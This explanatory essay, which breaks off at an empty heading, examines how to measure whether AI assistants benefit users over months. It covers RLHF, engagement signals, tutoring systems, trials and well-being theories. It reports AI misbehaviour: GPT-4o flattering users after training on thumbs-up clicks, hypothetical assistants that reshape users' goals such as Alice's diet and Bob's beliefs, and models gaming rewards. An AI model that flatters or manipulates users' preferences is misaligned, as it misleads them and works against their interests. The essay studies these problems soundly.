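# Measuring whether an AI system benefits its users over months

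## How AI assistants and tutoring systems are judged

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many people use one for months to write, study, program or talk over their problems. Developers mostly judge an assistant by what happens within a session, meaning one uninterrupted conversation between a user and the system. They look at whether a reader prefers its reply to another, whether the user clicks a thumbs-up, and whether the user finishes the task. These measurements, recorded during a session or right after it, are called in-session signals. To find out whether months of use leave people better off than they would otherwise have been, researchers need to measure an outcome at a later date and compare users with people who did something else.

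Education researchers faced this question earlier. Since the late 1960s they have built intelligent tutoring systems, which coach students through problems step by step, and schools wanted to know whether students knew more after practising with them. The methods developed from that work apply to chat assistants with little change.

### Training an assistant on human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, includes an example in which such a model is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator and a string of unrelated calendar entries.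 A model with further training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), answers in two sentences and stops.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then compared replies. For each prompt a contractor saw between four and nine replies from the model and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse reply. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the network so that the numbers reproduce the contractors' choices under the rule

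P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, a contractor should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if reply A scores one point higher, the contractor should prefer it about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the assistant writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because an assistant that drifts too far can produce replies that score well for bad reasons.

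The reward model correctly predicted contractors' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% for contractors whose rankings were not used to train it. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs, so the model's accuracy had little room to improve.

The timing of the ratings matters more for measuring later benefit. Contractors judged each reply when they read it, before anyone had acted on it, and they were usually not the people who had asked. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted, and they acknowledge that this guess could be wrong. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one reply and ended with the score, so nothing the user did later could change it.

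Companies have added many steps to the training process since 2022, and RLHF is now one part of it. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers reward correctness directly. They also use AI models in place of human raters. By Lambert's figures, a judgment costs less than a cent from a model and a dollar or more from a person. The AI judge may use a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, or a rubric, which is a checklist written by a person or a model for one particular prompt. These methods change who or what does the judging, but the judgment still comes at about the same point, at the end of a reply or a task.

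### Signals from people using the product

Once an assistant is deployed, it can also be judged by its users' reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of replies get one, which is still plenty at Meta's scale. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the reply and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

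Meta ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to the different versions and comparing what they did. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the moderate weight on hearts than to the one with no weight, and 28% more to the version with the highest weight.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an added reward in training. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users. Before a release, the company also gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

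Users give a thumb or a heart within seconds or minutes of a reply. An A/B test can run for as long as the company likes, but it usually still counts in-session signals. The longest follow-up in Meta's work was two weeks. Han and colleagues checked whether people who gave more hearts on their first day were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. This is a correlation, even after adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, and continued use doesn't show whether the chatbot served users well or made them dependent. Han and colleagues also warn that very slow signals, including continued use, can be much harder to model than hearts, which gives developers a practical reason to train on the quick ones.

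### One algebra problem in a tutoring system

A tutoring system gathers signals even faster, after every line the student writes. Koedinger, one of the developers of the Cognitive Tutor programs for school mathematics, used the equation 3(2x − 5) = 9 as an example in a talk. A student can multiply out the bracket to get 6x − 15 = 9, or divide both sides by 3 to get 2x − 5 = 3, and both lead to x = 4. A student who multiplies only the first term in the bracket gets 6x − 5 = 9 and, if not corrected, x = 7/3.

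A tutoring program that checks only final answers can report little more than whether the answer is right. VanLehn's *What does the Interaction Plateau imply for Lifelong Learning Companions?* calls this answer-based tutoring and contrasts it with step-based tutoring, in which the program checks each line as the student enters it. A Cognitive Tutor does this by comparing the student's line with the lines that can be produced by a built-in model of the problem-solving knowledge the student is supposed to acquire. The National Academies' *Technology and Assessment* (2002) calls this technique model tracing. The program accepts any correct line the model can produce, so the student can follow any of those paths, and it flags a wrong line immediately.

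In Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn uses as his example, a wrong step turns red and the program offers a sequence of hints. The first is about the goal, the second teaches the principle, and the last, the "bottom-out" hint, gives the step away. For the algebra problem, the hints might be "remove the bracket," "the 3 multiplies every term inside it," and "write 6x − 15 = 9." A student who clicks through to the end can finish the problem without learning anything, so tutors of this kind usually credit a step only if the student got it right on the first attempt without a hint.

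The tutoring system uses that record to keep a running estimate of what the student knows, skill by skill. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes an inner loop that gives feedback and hints within a problem and an outer loop that uses the estimate to help select the next problem. The best-known way to compute the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which treats each skill as something the student either has or lacks and, after every attempt, updates the probability that the student has it.

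In an invented example, the program starts with a 0.40 chance that the student can multiply out a bracket. It assumes that a student who has the skill still slips one time in ten, that a student who lacks it guesses right one time in five, and that each attempt teaches the skill to 15% of those who lacked it. After the student writes the incorrect line 6x − 5 = 9, the chance that they already had the skill is (0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.08. Allowing for learning from the attempt raises this to 0.22. Three correct attempts on later problems then raise the estimate to 0.62, 0.90 and 0.98.

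The program sets problems on the same skill until that estimate passes a threshold, often 0.95, and then moves the student on to new material. Educators call this rule mastery learning. The student in the example needs four problems, but a student who got the first two right would need only two.

But this estimate relies on problems inside the program and on the program's own assumptions. To find out whether students know more algebra than they would have known without the program, researchers have to test them outside it and compare them with other students. Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Pedagogy-driven Evaluation of Generative AI-powered Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, find that researchers judged older systems partly by self-reports and partly by learning gains of this kind. They find that much of the evaluation of tutors built on language models has shifted to the replies. Chat assistants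 are judged in much the same way. Software scores how closely a reply resembles a model answer, or people and other AI models rate its teaching quality. Some of the automatic measures give high scores even to a reply like "Hello". Vanacore and colleagues mention a Google evaluation of five AI systems for learning that compared which ones expert tutors preferred but did not measure any effect on students.

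### Randomised trials and effect sizes

Students who choose to use a tutoring program may be more motivated than those who do not, or further behind, so comparing the two groups mixes these differences with the program's effect. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the program at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and larger groups tend to differ less. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the program had an effect.

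Meta's A/B test was, in this sense, a very large randomised trial. It compared versions of the same assistant by counting heart reactions. A trial of whether an assistant benefits people could assign them in the same way, but it would have to follow them for longer and measure something about them. For many purposes, it would also need a comparison group without the assistant.

Studies measure outcomes in different units, so researchers usually convert results to an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. The SD measures how widely individuals vary. If algebra scores have an SD of 15 points and the tutored group averages 3 points more than the comparison group, the effect size is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. An effect of 0.4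 SD would move the same student to about the 66th percentile, and an effect of 2 SD to the 98th.

VanLehn cites a 1984 summary of studies in which computer-assisted instruction came out 0.4 standard deviations (SD) ahead of ordinary classes, and a report by Benjamin Bloom from the same year in which human tutoring came out 2 SD ahead. He doubts that the tutors deserve the credit for Bloom's result and attributes it to a strict threshold, since the tutored students had to reach 90% on each unit before they moved on. Another of Bloom's groups stayed in a classroom, had to reach 80%, and came out 1 SD ahead of ordinary classes. An effect size is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what each group did.

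Another difficulty in trials outside the laboratory is that people do not always use what they are given. Suppose a trial offers a program to 1,000 students. Half of them use it and gain 0.4 SD, and the other half never log in and gain nothing. The average gain over all 1,000 is 0.2 SD. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the system whether or not the person uses it. It understates what the program does for someone who uses it, but dropping the students who never logged in would leave a self-selected group, and the trial would lose the protection of random assignment. The intention-to-treat effect is also the figure a school needs when it decides whether to buy the program.

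A tutoring product may also include more than software. According to *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026), students on the Cognitive Tutor mathematics courses spend 40% of course time on the program and 60% on teacher-led classroom activities. A trial that compares such a course with a school's usual one measures the combined effect of the program and the classroom activities.

### The alignment myopia argument

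Developers of AI assistants can run very large randomised comparisons, but they mostly use them to count reactions. This raises a worry that Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), at Google Research and Google DeepMind, call "alignment myopia" in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its users and developers have reason to want. The paper defines myopia in this work as a "narrow focus on immediate preferences, and insufficient attention to longer-term consequences". For example, an assistant that always agrees may comfort a person today but, over many conversations, weaken their capacity for self-reflection or for settling conflicts. The paper describes similar tensions in thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and the sense of being in charge of one's own decisions. It adds that training is only one of several causes of such effects.

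The argument rests on three premises, although Denton and colleagues do not lay them out in a list.

The claim that training favours what pleases in the moment would have to be supported by records of which signals a developer uses and how much each one counts, and by experiments like Meta's, which train otherwise identical models with and without a signal and compare their behaviour. A developer's own account can also help. In its statement on the April 2025 update, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". But favouring immediate results and favouring what pleases users are separate claims that need separate evidence. A reward for a correct proof, for example, is immediate but has little to do with pleasing anybody. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behaviour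 among its reward signals, along with whether users like the answer. It does not give the weights, and the claim depends heavily on them.

The AI assistant that users rate higher is sometimes not the one that benefits them more later. This claim is about how ratings rank assistants, not whether AI use harms people. A trial might find that students with an assistant learn less than students without one, even if the higher-rated of two assistants was always the better one. The direct test would randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant, collect their ratings along the way, and measure an outcome months later. It would support the claim if the higher-rated version left people worse off than the other did. Indirect evidence could combine one study showing that some behaviour raises ratings with another showing that the same behaviour lowers the later outcome. One solid case would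 show that this sometimes happens, but how much anyone should worry depends on how often it happens and how large the loss is, which is much harder to find out.

Besides its A/B tests, OpenAI describes question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests, and hands-on sessions in which staff get a feel for the model. Nothing on that list follows a person for months, which suggests that present evaluations would miss slow effects on users. The list does not settle the question, because a short test can still catch a behaviour with slow effects if someone already knows which behaviour to look for, as a doctor can measure blood pressure without waiting for a stroke. Stronger evidence would come from running the usual evaluations on models whose later effects on users are already known to differ, and checking whether the results put them in the right order.

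If these premises all hold, an assistant could improve on every measure its developer tracks while its users fare worse than they would have with a different version, and normally nobody would find out. Users might still be better off with either version than with no assistant, so this doesn't imply that assistants do harm. Any one of the premises could also be false. If ratings closely track later benefit, quick feedback is good enough and costs far less than a trial that lasts months. If existing tests do catch the gap, developers can correct for it before each release. The premises and both of these possibilities assume some agreement on what counts as a benefit, for whom and by what date, which Denton and colleagues say any longer-term approach will have to specify.

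## What counts as a benefit to the user

The benefit of a system to its users is a difference between two average outcomes. At horizon T, the time between the start of use and the measurement, it is

benefit at T = E[Y_T | system] − E[Y_T | alternative].

Y_T is the outcome at time T, on a scale where higher is better. E is the expected value, which a trial estimates with an average. The first term is the average outcome if a group of people have the system, and the second is the average if the same people have the alternative instead. Nobody can be observed in both situations, so a trial compares two randomly assigned groups.

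The invented figures below are average essay marks out of 100 for three groups of students. The students write the take-home essays with whatever help their group has, and the supervised essay without help.

| Group | Take-home essay, week 1 | Take-home essay, month 6 | Supervised essay, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 72 | 73 | 61 |
| No extra help | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Weekly human tutor | 65 | 70 | 69 |

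Whether the assistant benefits students depends on the outcome, the alternative and the date. Compared with no extra help, it raises take-home essay scores by 10 points in week 1 and 8 points in month 6, but it lowers supervised essay scores by 3 points in month 6. Compared with the tutor, it raises take-home essay scores by only 3 points in month 6.

Students with the assistant improved by a point on take-home essays, but students without it improved more, so the first group's lead shrank. Comparing only the first group's scores before and after would therefore be misleading. An average can also hide how a benefit is spread. An average benefit of 8 points could mean that every student gains 8, or that half gain 20 and the other half lose 4.

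### Candidates for the outcome

Choosing which outcome to measure is especially hard because people disagree about what makes a life go better. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

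For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure's value depends on its duration and intensity, so a hedonist would want to add up how people felt over the whole period. The WHO-5 questionnaire, which the World Health Organization republished for open use (WHO, 2024), comes close to this. Respondents report how much of the time in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interest them. Each of the five answers scores 0 to 5, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. A score below 50 suggests poor well-being and is a reason to check for conditions such as depression. Because each questionnaire covers two weeks, a researcher would need 13 rounds to cover half a year without gaps.

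Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the best-known objection to hedonism. The imagined machine would give a person the lifelong experience of, say, writing a great novel, and the person wouldn't know that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had.

Desire theorists identify well-being with getting what one wants. Economists favoured this approach partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. But satisfying a momentary want can be disastrous, and adding up all the wants a person satisfies over a lifetime gives an odd result, as Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. The drug is free and gives no pleasure, but every morning it creates a strong desire for more, which the person taking it then satisfies. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the addiction makes this person's life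 better. An assistant that got its users into the habit of checking in with it would also score well by this measure.

One revision of the desire theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another counts only what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. This is meant to handle cases like a monk, raised in a monastery, who turns down work as a gardener because he has no idea what it is like. Critics object that the second revision still implies that counting blades of grass would benefit a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants to do that above all.

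Preferences in the moment, in hindsight and after full reflection need different measurements. A thumbs-up records what a user prefers in the moment. Health researchers measure preferences in hindsight with the Decision Regret Scale, on which people rate five statements such as "It was the right decision". No standard instrument measures what people would want after full reflection, although a researcher can give them information and time before asking what they want.

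An objective list contains things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge and friendship. Some philosophers also require that the person enjoy or want the thing. Abilities and health fit naturally on such a list, and researchers can measure them with tests and medical examinations. Income is mostly a means to other things, but it is easy to check in payroll records.

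Progress on a user's own goals falls between the desire theories and the lists. In goal attainment scaling, a method from mental health services, each person sets a goal at the start and describes five possible results, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2. Researchers can then average scores across people who want different things, but a high score is easier to get with a modest goal.

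### Conflicting preferences within one person

People can keep doing something they want to stop doing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would not raise this problem.

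Their model divides the user of an online feed into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. To this self an item is worth v on average, and seeing it costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that the forward-looking self still wants more. Once that self has had enough, the impulsive self may keep the user there anyway, with probability p at each item. For a user who visits the platform, the expected value of a session to the forward-looking self, and its expected length in items, are

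value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no impulsive pull (p = 0), the user sees 5 items on average and gets a value of 2.5. If the content becomes more tempting and p rises to 0.5, the average session grows to 6 items and its value falls to 1.5. If the content instead stays interesting for longer, so that q rises to about 0.83 while p stays at 0, the average session also grows to 6 items, but its value rises to 3. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

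Making the content more tempting lengthens sessions until p reaches about 0.71, where the user sees 7.5 items and gets a value of zero. Beyond that point, the forward-looking self expects a loss and stays away. A platform that adjusted only p to maximize session length would therefore end up where the user gains nothing, even if, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume, it only wanted to make users happy.

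The model was built for posts and videos, but a chatbot that ends each reply with a tempting offer to continue could raise p in the same way. The model assumes that the forward-looking self is always right. This is easy to accept when the temptation is potato chips, but harder when someone plans to work every evening and, when evening comes, would rather rest.

### Construct validity

Nobody can observe well-being or loneliness directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that evaluators of AI systems borrow a procedure from the social sciences. Evaluators would first narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition, then build an instrument to fit it, and then examine the instrument and its scores. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets users and policymakers debate what "loneliness" should mean without knowing how the score is calculated. An instrument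 has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as expected of scores that reflect the thing defined.

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how psychologists checked this for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements with which people judge their lives overall. Answers rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 66% of the variation. As the psychologists had expected, scores correlated strongly with other measures of how people judge their lives and less with measures of mood or self-esteem. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they remained and how far they directed their own learning, which psychologists regard as adequate (a perfect correlation would be 1).

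Alexandrova and Haybron argue that such checks are sound in principle but too easy to pass. Almost everything correlates with almost everything else in well-being research, so two scales can both look valid yet produce different results on whether money or relationships matter more. In one global survey, people's judgments of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their reported feelings were more closely related to whether they had been treated with respect, had friends to count on or had learned something new. Statistics alone can't show which measure is better, because that depends on what well-being is. If an assistant raised its users' pay but left them with fewer friends, a trial could find a gain on one scale and a loss on the other.

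Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another. One example is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose 20 questions include how often people feel that they lack companionship. Someone who regards a chatbot as a companion could truthfully answer "never" even if they talk to no one but the chatbot. Before using the scale in a chatbot trial, researchers should find out whether such respondents are counting the chatbot when they answer.

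Instead of giving people questionnaires, researchers could have a language model estimate their scores from what they type. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) see promise in this but warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations, tied to the context that produced them.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user wants an essay finished and does not want a lesson. If benefit means getting what the user wants now, a good essay is a benefit. If it means gaining goods on an objective list that includes knowledge, a user who would otherwise have written the essay may have lost something. Much depends on why the user needs the essay. Someone writing a one-off letter to a landlord may not need to write better, while a student on a writing course has a larger goal that the finished essay could defeat. Denton and colleagues similarly worry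 about AI bridging a skill gap that the user will eventually need to close. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want assistants trained for long-term well-being when people bring them personal problems, but accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for summaries, coding and similar work. That target seems right for the letter and wrong for the student, although the two requests may look identical. Unaided writing ability should therefore count as a benefit for users who need it, and a trial has to ask users at the start whether they do.

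**A lonely person feels better and sees friends less.** A hedonist would call this a benefit if the improvement in mood lasted. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say the person has also lost something, and a desire theorist would ask whether they wanted to see their friends or only to stop feeling lonely. The length of the study matters too, because a person could feel better for three months and miss the lost friends after a year. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had moderate social networks, and other work linking sustained use to withdrawal. An average over all users could hide both patterns, and a loneliness score alone would not show that someone was seeing friends less. Mitchell and colleagues describe a four-week trial that measured loneliness and time with other people separately,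 so it could at least show whether one improved while the other got worse.

**The AI has changed the user's goals.** Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In a version of this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the assistant caused the change. During training, soothing Alice's health worries had satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a diet that might have horrified her at the start. The assistant benefited her when scored by her final goals but harmed her when scored by her original ones.

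Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences count, and find a fault in each. One rule scores every moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In their example, an AI system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but as a convert he rates each further one at +100, so his total is positive by the third exposure and the conversion counts as a net benefit. Under a rule that uses only his final preferences, even the first exposure counts in the system's favour.

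Using his initial preferences would rule this out if he started as a sceptic, but under the same rule, a change of outlook in therapy could never count as progress. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet. If an assistant pushes him into becoming one, that would count as a benefit under this rule, even though it leaves him averse to his new life.

One of the eight rules uses the preferences that people would have had without the AI. Nobody can know these for an individual, but the no-AI group in a randomised trial shows how people's goals shift over the same months. Researchers could record goals in both groups at the start and end. If the final goals differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the AI has changed them.

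Carroll and colleagues also propose calling a system "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as no AI under every set of preferences the person could come to have. A trial could use a weaker version of this test and report a clear benefit only when the user is better off with the system by both their initial and final goals. Many cases would have no verdict under this weaker test. The full test is stricter still, and in Bob's case only a system that does nothing passes it.

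**A user can regret advice that was sound when given.** Suppose someone asks whether to join a young company. The assistant describes the odds accurately and recommends the job, but the company fails a year later. The user's regret is evidence about how things turned out, but only weak evidence about the advice. Averaging over many users removes much of this problem. If choices turn out well 80% of the time with the assistant's advice and 60% of the time without it, 200 of every 1,000 advised users have a bad outcome they may regret, compared with 400 of every 1,000 in the other group, so the trial still finds a benefit.

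Averaging across users doesn't cancel out bad luck when one event hits everyone, as when an assistant steers thousands of users into an industry that then collapses for reasons nobody could have foreseen. An assessor would have to judge the advice only by the facts available when it was given. Anderson and colleagues list reduced regret among the delayed outcomes that developers should reward. If people regret acting on advice more readily than they regret doing nothing, training to reduce regret would favour timid advice.

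### The paternalism objection

If researchers measure whether an assistant benefits people, it may seem that somebody other than the user is deciding what is good for the user. The objection can be set out in five steps:

1. Measuring benefit requires a choice of outcome, and researchers or developers make that choice.
2. Users disagree about what is good for them, so any outcome will conflict with what some of them want.
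3. Developers change their assistants to improve whatever they measure.
4. Some users will then have an assistant that steers them, for their own good and without their consent, towards something they did not choose.
5. It is wrong to treat competent adults this way, so developers should not measure benefit.

The fourth step describes paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because of a belief that this will be good for them. A trial whose participants have agreed to take part does not do this. Measuring an outcome is also different from imposing it, since a researcher can believe that knowledge is good for everyone and still oppose forcing it on anyone. This distinction is a good answer to objections to the trials themselves, but a weaker answer to the third step,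 because developers do train on what they measure, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up clicks.

Users could choose the goal themselves. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode in which the user decides whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This weakens the second and fourth steps, since the assistant would be helping people towards goals they had chosen. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Relying on the user's choice also gets harder over months, because people can change their minds. Alice agreed in the spring that her assistant should refuse to order fast food, but by the summer she objects when it does.

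Researchers can also report several outcomes separately, such as mood, time with friends, unaided skill and progress on chosen goals, so that readers can apply their own weights. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes to include, and testing more of them makes false positives more likely. With 20 outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, a system with no effects would show one apparent effect on average. Naming a few main outcomes in advance reduces that risk.

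The first two steps apply equally to current practice. A developer that trains on thumbs-up clicks has already chosen momentary preference as the outcome, usually without asking users whether they agree. Defenders of "nudges", which are changes in how options are presented, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and that the placement will affect what people eat.

The objection is strongest when an assistant withholds something. Suppose a trial finds that students learn more when they write their own essays, and a developer responds by making its assistant refuse to write them. Refusing an adult student who never agreed to this is arguably paternalistic. An assistant that wrote the essay and mentioned the finding would leave the decision to the student.

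## Ratings, engagement and task success as stand-ins for benefit

Waiting six months to learn whether an assistant helped anyone is slow and expensive, so developers rely on proxies, which are measures used in place of the outcome they care about. Ratings, time spent and completed tasks are proxies when someone treats them as signs of user benefit.

Developers mostly need a proxy for choosing between versions of an assistant. The version that scores higher on the proxy should also be the one that leaves users better off by the end of the chosen period. It isn't enough that people who give high ratings also tend to fare well, because cheerful people may rate everything highly and do well whichever version they get.

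### How a proxy fails

Some proxies measure something other than benefit. A student who rates an explanation may be rating how easy it was to follow rather than how much they can now do alone. If so, collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of ease more precise.

Other proxies measure the right thing imprecisely. If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the replies they rate from one version and 81% from another, and each version has 500 ratings, the one-point gap could easily be chance. Each version would need about 12,500 ratings for the gap to be twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for taking a difference seriously. Companies with millions of users can collect that many in a day, so random noise is rarely their main problem.

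Collecting more ratings does not reduce bias. In another invented case, version A satisfies 60% of its users and version B satisfies 55%. Every satisfied user clicks thumbs-up. Half of A's dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, so A's share of thumbs-up is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%. Version B is so friendly that only a quarter of its dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, so its share is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.11), or 83%. B scores higher even though it satisfies fewer users. If half of each version's dissatisfied users had clicked thumbs-down, both scores would still have been too high, but A would have scored higher.

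A proxy can also stop tracking benefit once somebody optimises for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Before a system is trained on likes, the replies users like may mostly be the accurate ones. Training on likes rewards anything that earns them, including flattery, so the link between likes and accuracy weakens. A developer has to check that link again after training, because an earlier check cannot detect the change.

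### Evidence from classrooms

Students can finish problems in a tutoring system without thinking about the material, so completion doesn't always indicate learning. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied students who "gamed the system" by exploiting the program's feedback. Some clicked through the hints until the program gave them the answer. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepted one.

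The team watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-period lesson on scatterplots. Two observers went round the classes in a fixed order, watching one student at a time for 20 seconds from the corner of their eye. The students took a test before and after the lesson.

Gaming took up only 3% of the time, but students who did more of it scored lower on the final test (a correlation of −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time and had a weaker correlation with scores (−0.19), which could be due to chance. Measuring engagement by time at the screen would have picked up the chatting but not the gaming.

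The gamers may have scored lower because they knew less to begin with. The eight students who gamed most averaged 44% on the final test, and the 53 who never gamed averaged 78%, but the first group had started at 8% and the second at 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore compared the eight with 24 students who had started about equally low and never gamed. Those students averaged 68%, which is still 24 points higher. With only eight heavy gamers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

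A patient student can still get through a mastery learning program by gaming it, even though a step earns no credit after a hint or a wrong answer. The programs eventually run out of new problems and repeat old ones, and teachers move slow students on so that they don't fall too far behind. Some designers put delays between hints, but Baker reports in *Closing the Loop* that such obstacles appear to lead students to find new ways of gaming. Programs that detect gaming and respond to it have had more success, and some have improved learning, but they take a long time to build. Similarly, an AI model may find new ways to earn undeserved rewards after a developer removes one.

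Baker and colleagues tested students at the end of the lesson. Students at the US Air Force Academy can be compared over a much longer period, because the Academy assigns them to professors at random and requires them all to take the later courses that build on introductory calculus. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the Academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They compared calculus professors by their students' ratings, by results in the calculus course, and by the same students' results in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Every calculus class had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor marked one exam question for all the students, so a lenient marker could not give their own class an advantage.

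Carrell and West ranked the professors on each measure and compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Professors whom students rated as more effective in helping them learn tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings and the seventh-best calculus results.

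The differences were small, though. A professor one SD better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 SD, whether in calculus or in later courses. By the paper's estimates, a professor rated one point higher would lower later results by about 0.02 SD.

Calculus results were not a good proxy either. Professors' rankings by calculus results and by results in later courses had a correlation of −0.68, but the statistical model behind the rankings implies a much weaker correlation of about −0.15, with a margin of error that includes positive values. An earlier version of the paper, which covered more subjects, concluded that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement (Carrell and West). There is fairly good evidence that ratings failed to identify the professors who helped most in the long run, and weaker evidence that they favoured the ones who did harm.

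Nobody knows why the less experienced professors' students did better in calculus but worse in later courses. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it. Carrell and West also mention that students with a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards. In that case, results in later courses would partly reflect the students' effort and would themselves be a flawed proxy for good teaching.

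Students can be wrong about which kind of teaching works better, even within a single class. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split each course into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group tried problems together before the instructor showed them the solutions, while the other group watched a different instructor solve the same problems in a polished lecture. In the second class, on another topic, the groups swapped methods. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions.

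At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. After the active classes, students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than after the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower.

Of 17 students interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took the smoothness of a lecture as a sign of learning, and their own struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning more accurately. Near the start of another course, an instructor explained these findings in a 20-minute presentation. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students reported that their opinion of active learning had improved, but without a comparison group it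 isn't clear how much the presentation contributed.

The test came minutes after the class, so the experiment doesn't show which group remembered more months later. But it bears on Anderson and colleagues' claim that users can immediately judge whether an AI assistant has explained something clearly. This is plausible for a user who only wants to understand an answer well enough to use it. If the user wants to learn the subject, though, an assistant that solves each problem smoothly resembles the lecture, and a high rating may reflect the smoothness rather than learning.

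### Ratings of AI assistants

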